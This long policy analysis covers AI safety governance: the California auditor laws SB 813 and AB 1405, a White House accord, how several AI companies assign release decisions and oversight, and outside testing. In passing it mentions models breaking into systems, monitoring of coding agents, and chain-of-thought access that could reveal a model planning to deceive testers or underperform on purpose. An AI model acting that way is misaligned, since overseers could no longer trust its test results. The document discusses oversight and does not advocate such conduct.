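SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state has recognised as able to assess the risks of an AI system. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for recognition, explain how auditors apply, and decide when it will suspend them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an auditor depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. These considerations are close to the European Code's definition of independence. An auditor may accept payment from the company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the outcome of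 the assessment.

SB 813 states that no one has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model in California. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Press coverage has been less clear. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements", which accurately describes the rules for auditors but would be wrong if it meant that companies must have audits.

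SB 813 still gives companies an incentive to be audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company with a good audit could use it to show that it took care.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register.

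An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaces this ban with a general test of interests and relationships. It apparently allows an auditor to start negotiating for a job with the company days after signing a favourable report, unless the agency or a professional body objects.

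Neither law deals well with forms of dependence other than fees and jobs. To investigate OpenAI's July incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website. Few small evaluators could afford that much access themselves.

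### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while others list it as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the European Code, did not sign the accord.

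The accord is two pages long and sets out four layers, which Mascellino summarises.

**Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment. This includes monitoring for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure its models do not break into systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had done or nearly done in the preceding months.

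**An internal checking team.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.

**An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls are working.

An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

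This resembles the three lines model with an outsider added. The people who run the controls are the first line, and the board committee sits above everyone. The checking team is harder to classify. Its task, testing whether controls work, belongs to internal audit, the third line. But when the companies later set a date for creating the team, they said it would "monitor model safety", which is second-line work. If one team does both jobs, it will check its own monitoring, which the three lines model exists to prevent. The team's independence also depends on whether its head answers to the board or to the chief executive. A head who only sends reports to a board committee is less independent than one whom the committee hires, pays and can dismiss.

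The European Code normally requires outside evaluators before a release. The accord goes further by calling for an outsider to assess controls that apply during training as well. But the Code defines an independent evaluator and sets terms for access, and Mascellino reports nothing comparable in the accord.

The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed some with the administration's task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

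| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the in-house team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee, which will check compliance |

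Each company writes the minimum standards its auditor will check but, oddly, hires the auditor a month before those standards are due. Starting early could help if the auditor gets to comment on the drafts, but the auditor would then be judging standards it had helped to write. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only have to "aim" for the board meeting.

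Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". He reasoned that the companies have their own survival at stake and are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals can test each other's released models and publicise what they find, but they cannot see each other's failed internal tests, and they share an interest in avoiding stricter rules. Still, the deadlines are public and close, so outsiders should be able to tell by February 2027 which companies have at least hired someone.

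### Proposals that would go further

Several proposals would move more of the review outside the company, though none of them is law. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor on the premises could follow a model through training and internal use, which a yearly visit doesn't allow. But auditors who work alongside developers for years may come to share their assumptions, a common complaint about second-line staff.

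Virginia has passed HB 797, which only orders a study. A state commission must recommend how Virginia could license AI auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

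The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether its four layers should become law. An executive order in June 2026 also set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A future federal law could replace much of what the states have done, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois has tried to preserve its audit requirement for companies that choose to comply with a federal standard instead of the state's. It will allow this only if the federal standard requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

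### Trust but verify

Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in the wrong methods, and that waiting to regulate is also dangerous. The state therefore lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. What the state learns can inform stricter rules later.

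Specific tests written into law in 2024 would probably be useless for current models. According to SB 53's findings, not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail before the law. It is hard to regulate a practice that outsiders cannot see.

SB 53's weakness is that it relies far more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports but, unlike the European Commission, can't demand the test results behind them or evaluate a model. The attorney general can sue over a misleading statement, but needs a reason to suspect one, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If a company honestly believes in a test that is too easy, SB 53 is unlikely to expose the mistake. Ziosi and the co-authors partly agree, writing that SB 53 should not be the last step and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. After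 finishing the work, one of them joined Anthropic and an adviser to the report joined OpenAI.

Advocates of compulsory audits compare AI auditors with accountants. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws and advised on the Illinois bill, argues that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example supports the other side about as well, because Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and the risk of ruin had not stopped it from approving the accounts. A penalty after the harm is even less useful when a model could help someone make a weapon.

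The argument that companies still police themselves therefore seems right for California and New York, and for the accord until the auditors publish something. It will be less true of Illinois from 2028, when an outsider will check whether companies follow their own rules, though the companies will still write those rules.

| Duty | Can the company's own staff satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (all three states) | Yes |
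| Assess catastrophic risk and report the results at release (all three states) | Yes, but the company must say how far outsiders were involved |
| Use third parties to assess risk (all three states) | The company must describe its approach; the laws set no minimum |
| Set up internal governance (all three states) | Yes, in whatever form the company chooses |
| Assess risk from internal use and send the state summaries (all three states) | Yes |
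| Report critical safety incidents (all three states) | Yes |
| Yearly audit of compliance (Illinois, from 2028) | No |
| Assessment by a verification organisation (California) | Not required |
| Controls and internal checking team (accord) | Yes |
| External auditor (accord) | No, but the promise is voluntary |
| Independent board committee (accord) | No, it takes independent directors; this promise is voluntary too |

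## How the companies say they organise safety review

European and American rules leave most decisions about a model to the company that built it, so who can block a release depends largely on how the company is organised. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, alone or with one other officer, decides whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. Staff below that level can test, object and recommend. The board can intervene, but neither company normally needs board approval before a release.

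METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight, along with conditions for halting development, among the elements that companies' safety frameworks share, but METR also notes that each policy takes its own approach. The differences that matter for independence are mostly in the details, such as who appoints the reviewers and who is told when management overrules them.

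### OpenAI's advisory group

In its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the older *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it decides on a release. OpenAI says the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it contains most of the rules on who advises, who decides and what the board may do. But OpenAI has named the newer document as the framework that California's law obliges it to follow. The attorney general could argue that the reference makes the appendix binding too, but OpenAI could dispute this.

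The older framework covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by giving someone with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as bad as the worst known ones.

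Before a release, staff put their test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. If the model has reached the High level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger safeguards.

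If OpenAI's safety review group finds that users can easily get around a model's filters on questions about pathogens, it can recommend fixing the filters before release, but it can't hold the model back. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". They go to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can make them without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster".

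The chief executive or the same delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. One-year terms can provide the mix of experience and fresh perspectives that OpenAI wants, but a member who often recommends delay has reason to wonder whether leadership will reappoint them.

There is a reasonable case for a group that only advises. Someone has to weigh the danger of a release against the drawbacks of delay, and a committee that could veto releases without answering for the company's results might block too many of them. Having a single decision-maker also makes it clear who is to blame. These reasons support giving the decision to one accountable person, but not letting that person pick the advisers. The board could appoint the group and leave the rest of the procedure as it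 is.

Employees provide a modest check on leadership. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, so they could find out that leadership had overruled the group. Any employee can also report a suspected violation. But the framework does not require leadership to tell the board when it rejects the group's advice, a requirement that would be easy to add.

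### What OpenAI's board can do

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets what the company calls "visibility into processes". It can review leadership's decisions and require reports. Under the April 2025 framework, the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board as a whole.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI made several commitments. The committee would remain part of the foundation's board, and it could require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair would not sit on the for-profit company's board. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors would have to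 consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's power to block a release is, on paper, the strongest such power at either company. Its members are outside management and can use it without first proving that a model has crossed a threshold. But a release goes ahead unless the committee acts, so the members have to learn of any problem in time, mostly from the managers who want to release the model. If every release at the High level needed the committee's approval, management would have to make its case before the release.

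OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to another body, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited. This subsidiary is the official provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU. OpenAI does not say who these directors are, or whether they could refuse a model that the chief executive had approved. Parent companies often put their own employees on the boards of subsidiaries, so whether the Irish board is independent enough for the European Code depends on its members. If the board did refuse a model, the refusal would presumably apply only to Europe.

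OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the chief compliance officer and several other executives can propose them, and the company presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which seems to mean less than approval. OpenAI assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate, but does not commit to involving anyone from outside the company. If it finds that it has broken the European Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this.

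### Which models OpenAI's rules cover

The older framework covers more of what happens inside the company than the newer one does. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used only by staff, if those agents go substantially beyond earlier systems. If OpenAI expects a model still in training to pose a severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint to assess. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is one of the few questions on which the group makes the final decision.

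What staff must do before they use a model internally depends on the danger:

- A model at the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.
- A model at the High level for biology needs protection against theft, but needs safeguards against misuse only before an external release.
- For a model at the High level for AI research, the specific guidelines call only for protection against theft.

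The biology rule makes some sense, since a company can screen its employees and watch what they do. The rule for AI research is harder to defend because a model that speeds up AI research does much of that work inside the company, where it may have access to the code and tests for its successors. OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as a "potential response" for any model at the High level, and such a report would partly address this problem.

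At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but did not. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model the company placed at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training and was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

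OpenAI therefore had to decide what counts as safe enough for a Critical model when it already had one it wanted to release. Any company would find it hard to set a strict standard in that position. Doing so would have been easier in 2025, when it would not have delayed a particular product.

The new version may put more decisions on the development side. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that a company should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the 2025 framework, most models get their first formal review just before release. OpenAI has also started to let outside groups, including METR,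 work on its premises, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic sets out its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic treats its policy as a voluntary framework and handles legal duties that go beyond it in separate documents.

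The policy's main product is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

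The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about individual models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for safety work, handles reports of violations and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. Because the officer's approval is required, this one person has more formal authority than OpenAI's whole advisory group, which only makes recommendations.

The value of the second signature depends on whether the officer could refuse to sign. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", but does not say who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The policy also allows someone who runs research to hold the post, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A research leader understands the evidence better than almost anyone,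 but belongs to the first line of the three lines model. Under the European Code, an officer who also leads research could not serve as the executive who monitors risk.

Anthropic can release a model before the next Risk Report. It publishes a system card, a document describing a model's tests, with each release, and adds a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It leaves the risk analysis of other models to the next Risk Report. Since a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier, a model released just after that cut-off might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

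Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, all of those staff received the complete report. The company changed this because, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share that widely. Two hundred readers still far outnumber any committee, and some of them will know whether the report describes their work correctly.

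Employees can report violations anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. Because the Responsible Scaling Officer normally receives the reports, staff can also go to an executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a second body above management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic presented the trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to elect a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority.

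The trust and the board receive each Risk Report with the internal feedback, so they can read the staff's objections, but only after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. OpenAI does not promise its own committee access to staff objections. Ordinary reports do not need either body's approval, and the policy does not give the trust power to stop a release. The trust could press the directors it has elected, but that would probably take longer than a launch.

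In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve the reviewer, whoever requests the review. Management usually picks a company's outside reviewers, so these powers make review more independent if the trust uses them.

Unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic must have an external review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report leaves out that much. Whether a model is highly capable depends on a threshold for automated AI research, which it crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

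Anthropic narrowed the second condition in July. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady pace gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. That may be a fair way to forecast an acceleration. But the same definition also determines when an outsider has to read the report, and a model that does a large part of the research seems worth an outside review whether or not the overall pace increases.

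Anthropic activated part of its safety policy shortly before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part concerns automated research, the next heavily redacted Risk Report will need an outside reviewer.

Anthropic's policy bars external reviewing organisations, the people doing the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. Those people also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They may publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The policy has no comparable financial rule for the two people who approve the report, though they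 presumably have far more money at stake than any reviewer.

The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive about five weeks after the board saw the report, and even longer after management approved it. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust see a report, and may require this in future. That would make the reviews more useful to the people who could act on them.

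### Models that Anthropic keeps to itself

A Risk Report must cover a model used only inside Anthropic if it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either through misalignment in sensitive work or by automating research. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research fully on its own. Once Anthropic determines that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees may therefore have used the model for some time before the public learns about its risks.

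If the company decides to start using such a model between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. This lets reviewers compare what the company expected with what happened, but it can't prevent harm from the first weeks of use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal deployment, so the company has some procedure for that stage, although the policy does not specify who runs it.

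The same report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's assessment of misalignment risk. An AI reviewer can read everything quickly and owns no shares in the company. But if staff missed a flaw in the model or its predecessors, a model trained with the same methods seems especially likely to miss it too.

Some of Anthropic's strictest proposals on internal use are recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. It recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers have controls that stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing them. Anthropic's own commitments for that stage include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Its procedure for accepting risk still relies on the chief executive's judgment.

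### When a rival's risks count

Both companies may consider their competitors when deciding how much risk to accept, on the reasoning that a release adds little danger if another company already offers something equally dangerous. Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

This reasoning has some merit, but every company can use it. If five companies each compare themselves with the other four, each may conclude that it adds little risk, even when the total risk is unacceptable. Companies also know little about one another's unreleased models and safeguards, and a company that wants to launch has a motive to underrate its rivals' precautions.

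OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework does not require the board to approve the change.

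At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this rule as covering decisions based "partly" on such a comparison, which would include more cases than the current wording. If the chief executive and the officer decide what counts as major, they can avoid the extra approval by calling the comparison minor. The board and the trust would still receive the report afterwards and could object to that description.

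Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its policy, it had committed to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. A company will seldom be sure that either condition holds.

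On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that management will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But management can also end the pause, and the company's policy doesn't require agreement from anyone outside management unless the case for resuming relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

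### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific about who decides. It lets an "appropriate governance function" waive a full assessment, which could be any of several bodies. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model, including an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind, its AI lab. An outsider can't tell from a name like that whether the members also run products, or whether they could overrule someone who does.

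Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta also committed to stop developing any model that reached its highest risk level if the company could not reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework made employees called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. Both documents predate California's disclosure rules.

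### Two companies with a joint safety board

OpenAI built GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and Microsoft used it in its search engine, Bing. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both, which had to approve the release of their most capable models. In principle, reviewers from one company could refuse a launch by the other.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that they had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board had approved them afterwards.

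The reviewers here had separate employers and a formal right to approve, but neither helped, because Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on without asking. A joint board also needs practical control, such as a technical lock that opens only with its approval. An integrated firm has an advantage because all the engineers work for one chief executive, who can order them to stop.

The case is hard to compare with that of an ordinary customer such as a bank. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and wanted Bing to catch up with Google, so both companies gained from an early launch. A single episode of small tests also can't show how the board usually worked, but it does suggest that moving the decision to a second company helps little if that company is in just as much of a hurry to launch.

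### What a written rule can prove

Microsoft did not follow the joint board's rule. A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised and whom it has put in charge, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do day to day.

Anthropic's main protections against biological weapons include classifiers, programs that block dangerous conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these did not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The rule was in force throughout that period. Because of its duty to report, Anthropic disclosed the failure in its Risk Report of August 2026, but only after the problem had lasted eleven months.

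Anthropic also commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would check that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time, but might not discover that a safeguard described in it was switched off.

OpenAI already has outside auditors check its security through SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether controls worked over a period of time and not only whether they exist on paper. It could have an auditor review the Safety Advisory Group similarly, by sampling releases and checking what the group saw, what it recommended and what leadership did next. OpenAI's frameworks do not provide for this, although the White House accord may lead to something like it.

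The most convincing evidence that reviewers can say no would be a case where they did so against the chief executive's wishes, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed one. Management initiated the pauses the companies announced in 2026. This is to its credit, but the boards' powers remain untested in public.

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's published framework leaves the point open.

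| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Staff; outsiders for some deeper tests | Staff; outsiders "as appropriate" |
| Who reviews the results? | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Other employees and usually trusted outsiders |
| Who accepts the risk? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop a release? | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee under the 2025 agreements | The board and the trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise not stated |
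| What does the board see? | Processes, and any reports it asks for | Every Risk Report with internal feedback, after approval |
| Must the board hear when management overrules reviewers? | Not stated | Not directly, but it receives the feedback |
| Do the rules cover internal use? | Yes, for much more capable agents; the newer framework covers less | Yes, for models with significantly greater risks |
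| When must outsiders review the company's assessment? | Never under its own frameworks | When the trust asks, or for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |
| Who checks that staff follow the rules? | The company, in a yearly assessment | The company, and a third party about once a year |
| Who appoints the main internal reviewer? | Chief executive or a delegate | Not stated |
| Does internal reviewers' pay depend on launches? | Not stated | Not stated |

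## What surveys and outside reviews show about the companies' own assessments

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025 and 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument, and in the latest review it found the evidence inadequate. Outsiders know less about most other companies, which decide for themselves what to disclose. The broadest comparison relies on public documents and a questionnaire that four of the nine companies did not answer.

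### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

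Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades. Each expert graded only domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

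The individual findings are more useful here than the overall grades, which cover much more than how well a company assesses risk. Information sharing counts as much as risk assessment, so a company can raise its score by publishing more about the same practices. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Neither has much to do with whether a company tests its models well, though a campaigning organisation can reasonably care about both.

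The experts' main complaint about external testing was that almost no company has outsiders check its safety evaluations. The evidence sheet has "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, but the institute's staff looked at the documents for one leading model from each. Anthropic's entry therefore shows only that the documents for Claude Opus 4.7 did not mention an outside review. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, that spring, and the experts elsewhere credited Anthropic for providing for such reviews.

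Several companies let outsiders test a model before release. The experts doubted how independent these testers are, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are independent or free to publish.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their tests only after staff across the company had started using the model. The institute writes that no other company disclosed this timing, though its survey table also shows an answer of "before". Tests that finish after broad internal use has begun can still protect customers, but they come too late to protect the company's own systems. When asked how much testing it requires before internal use, OpenAI chose none of the standard answers. It wrote that internal use becomes a risk of its own as models get better at hacking, and described a system in which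 another model watches its coding agents.

The findings on governance mostly match the companies' own frameworks. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and an expert found that Meta's framework gave the board no power over releases. OpenAI also said that it has no written policy of notifying an outside authority when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

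### What answers and grades can show

A company's answers are most believable when they are unflattering. OpenAI had little reason to say that its outside tests finished late unless they did. Flattering answers are harder to interpret. When the institute asked how fully each company had implemented its safety framework, Google DeepMind said fully, Anthropic and Meta said "substantially", and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI may be behind, or it may have read the question more strictly. A company can also finish sooner if its framework promises less. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

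Expert grades add judgment about the documents, so they can reflect whether a framework names someone who can stop a release, but not whether that person would do it. Averaging the grades reduces any one expert's influence, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the experts make because they read the same evidence sheets. A low grade can mean that a company does little or that it publishes little. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found "not much to evaluate" on governance.

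The institute chose the indicators and the experts, some of whom have warned publicly about the dangers of AI. A company could reasonably object to these choices, but none of the nine appears to have published an objection to this edition.

### How outside testing works

Companies make most of the decisions about outside tests of their models. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, companies bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The forum says outside assessments can complement a company's own work but not replace it.

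Outsiders can do three kinds of work. They can confirm the company's assessment by repeating its tests, judging its methods, or checking whether its conclusions follow from its results. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. Or they can provide expertise the company lacks, such as in biology. Testers who bring their own methods seem most likely to find a danger the company missed, because their blind spots differ more from the company's. A good review of the company's methods should also reveal when a test is too easy, which repeating the test would not.

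The forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting secrets such as training data and weights. It also says that few organisations can do these assessments well. Both points favour the company when it negotiates access with assessors, because the company knows what information exists and the assessors have to work out what to ask for.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a more detailed account. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, some of its own results, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which might reveal plans to deceive them or underperform on purpose.

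OpenAI used outsiders differently for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To estimate what an attacker might achieve, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few outsiders could run such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to review its methods and results instead. Their comments led OpenAI to change the experiment, and it published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. This is good evidence that outside criticism can improve a company's tests before a release.

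In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their usual terms:

| Term | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | A version that answers any request, with its chain of thought if the tester needs it | A version without the filters relevant to the tester's field |
| Number of queries | Usually more than customers get, with a cap | More than customers get where needed, with a cap |
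| Records of testers' queries | None on request, where technically feasible | None, though testers share some results by agreement |
| Publication | Varies; results from before release need approval | The company publishes its own summary |

The survey also covered the longest continuous access that any outsider had before a release. Both answers in the institute's table are "more than two weeks", although companies could have chosen "more than three weeks". The longest tests in these answers were therefore shorter than the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice treats as normal.

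Testers who work for OpenAI before a release sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require testers to get written approval before publishing, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. They are freer to publish what they find in the released version. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit it to those reasons. METR has said that OpenAI's review of one METR report did not change the report's conclusions, so OpenAI may use this power sparingly.

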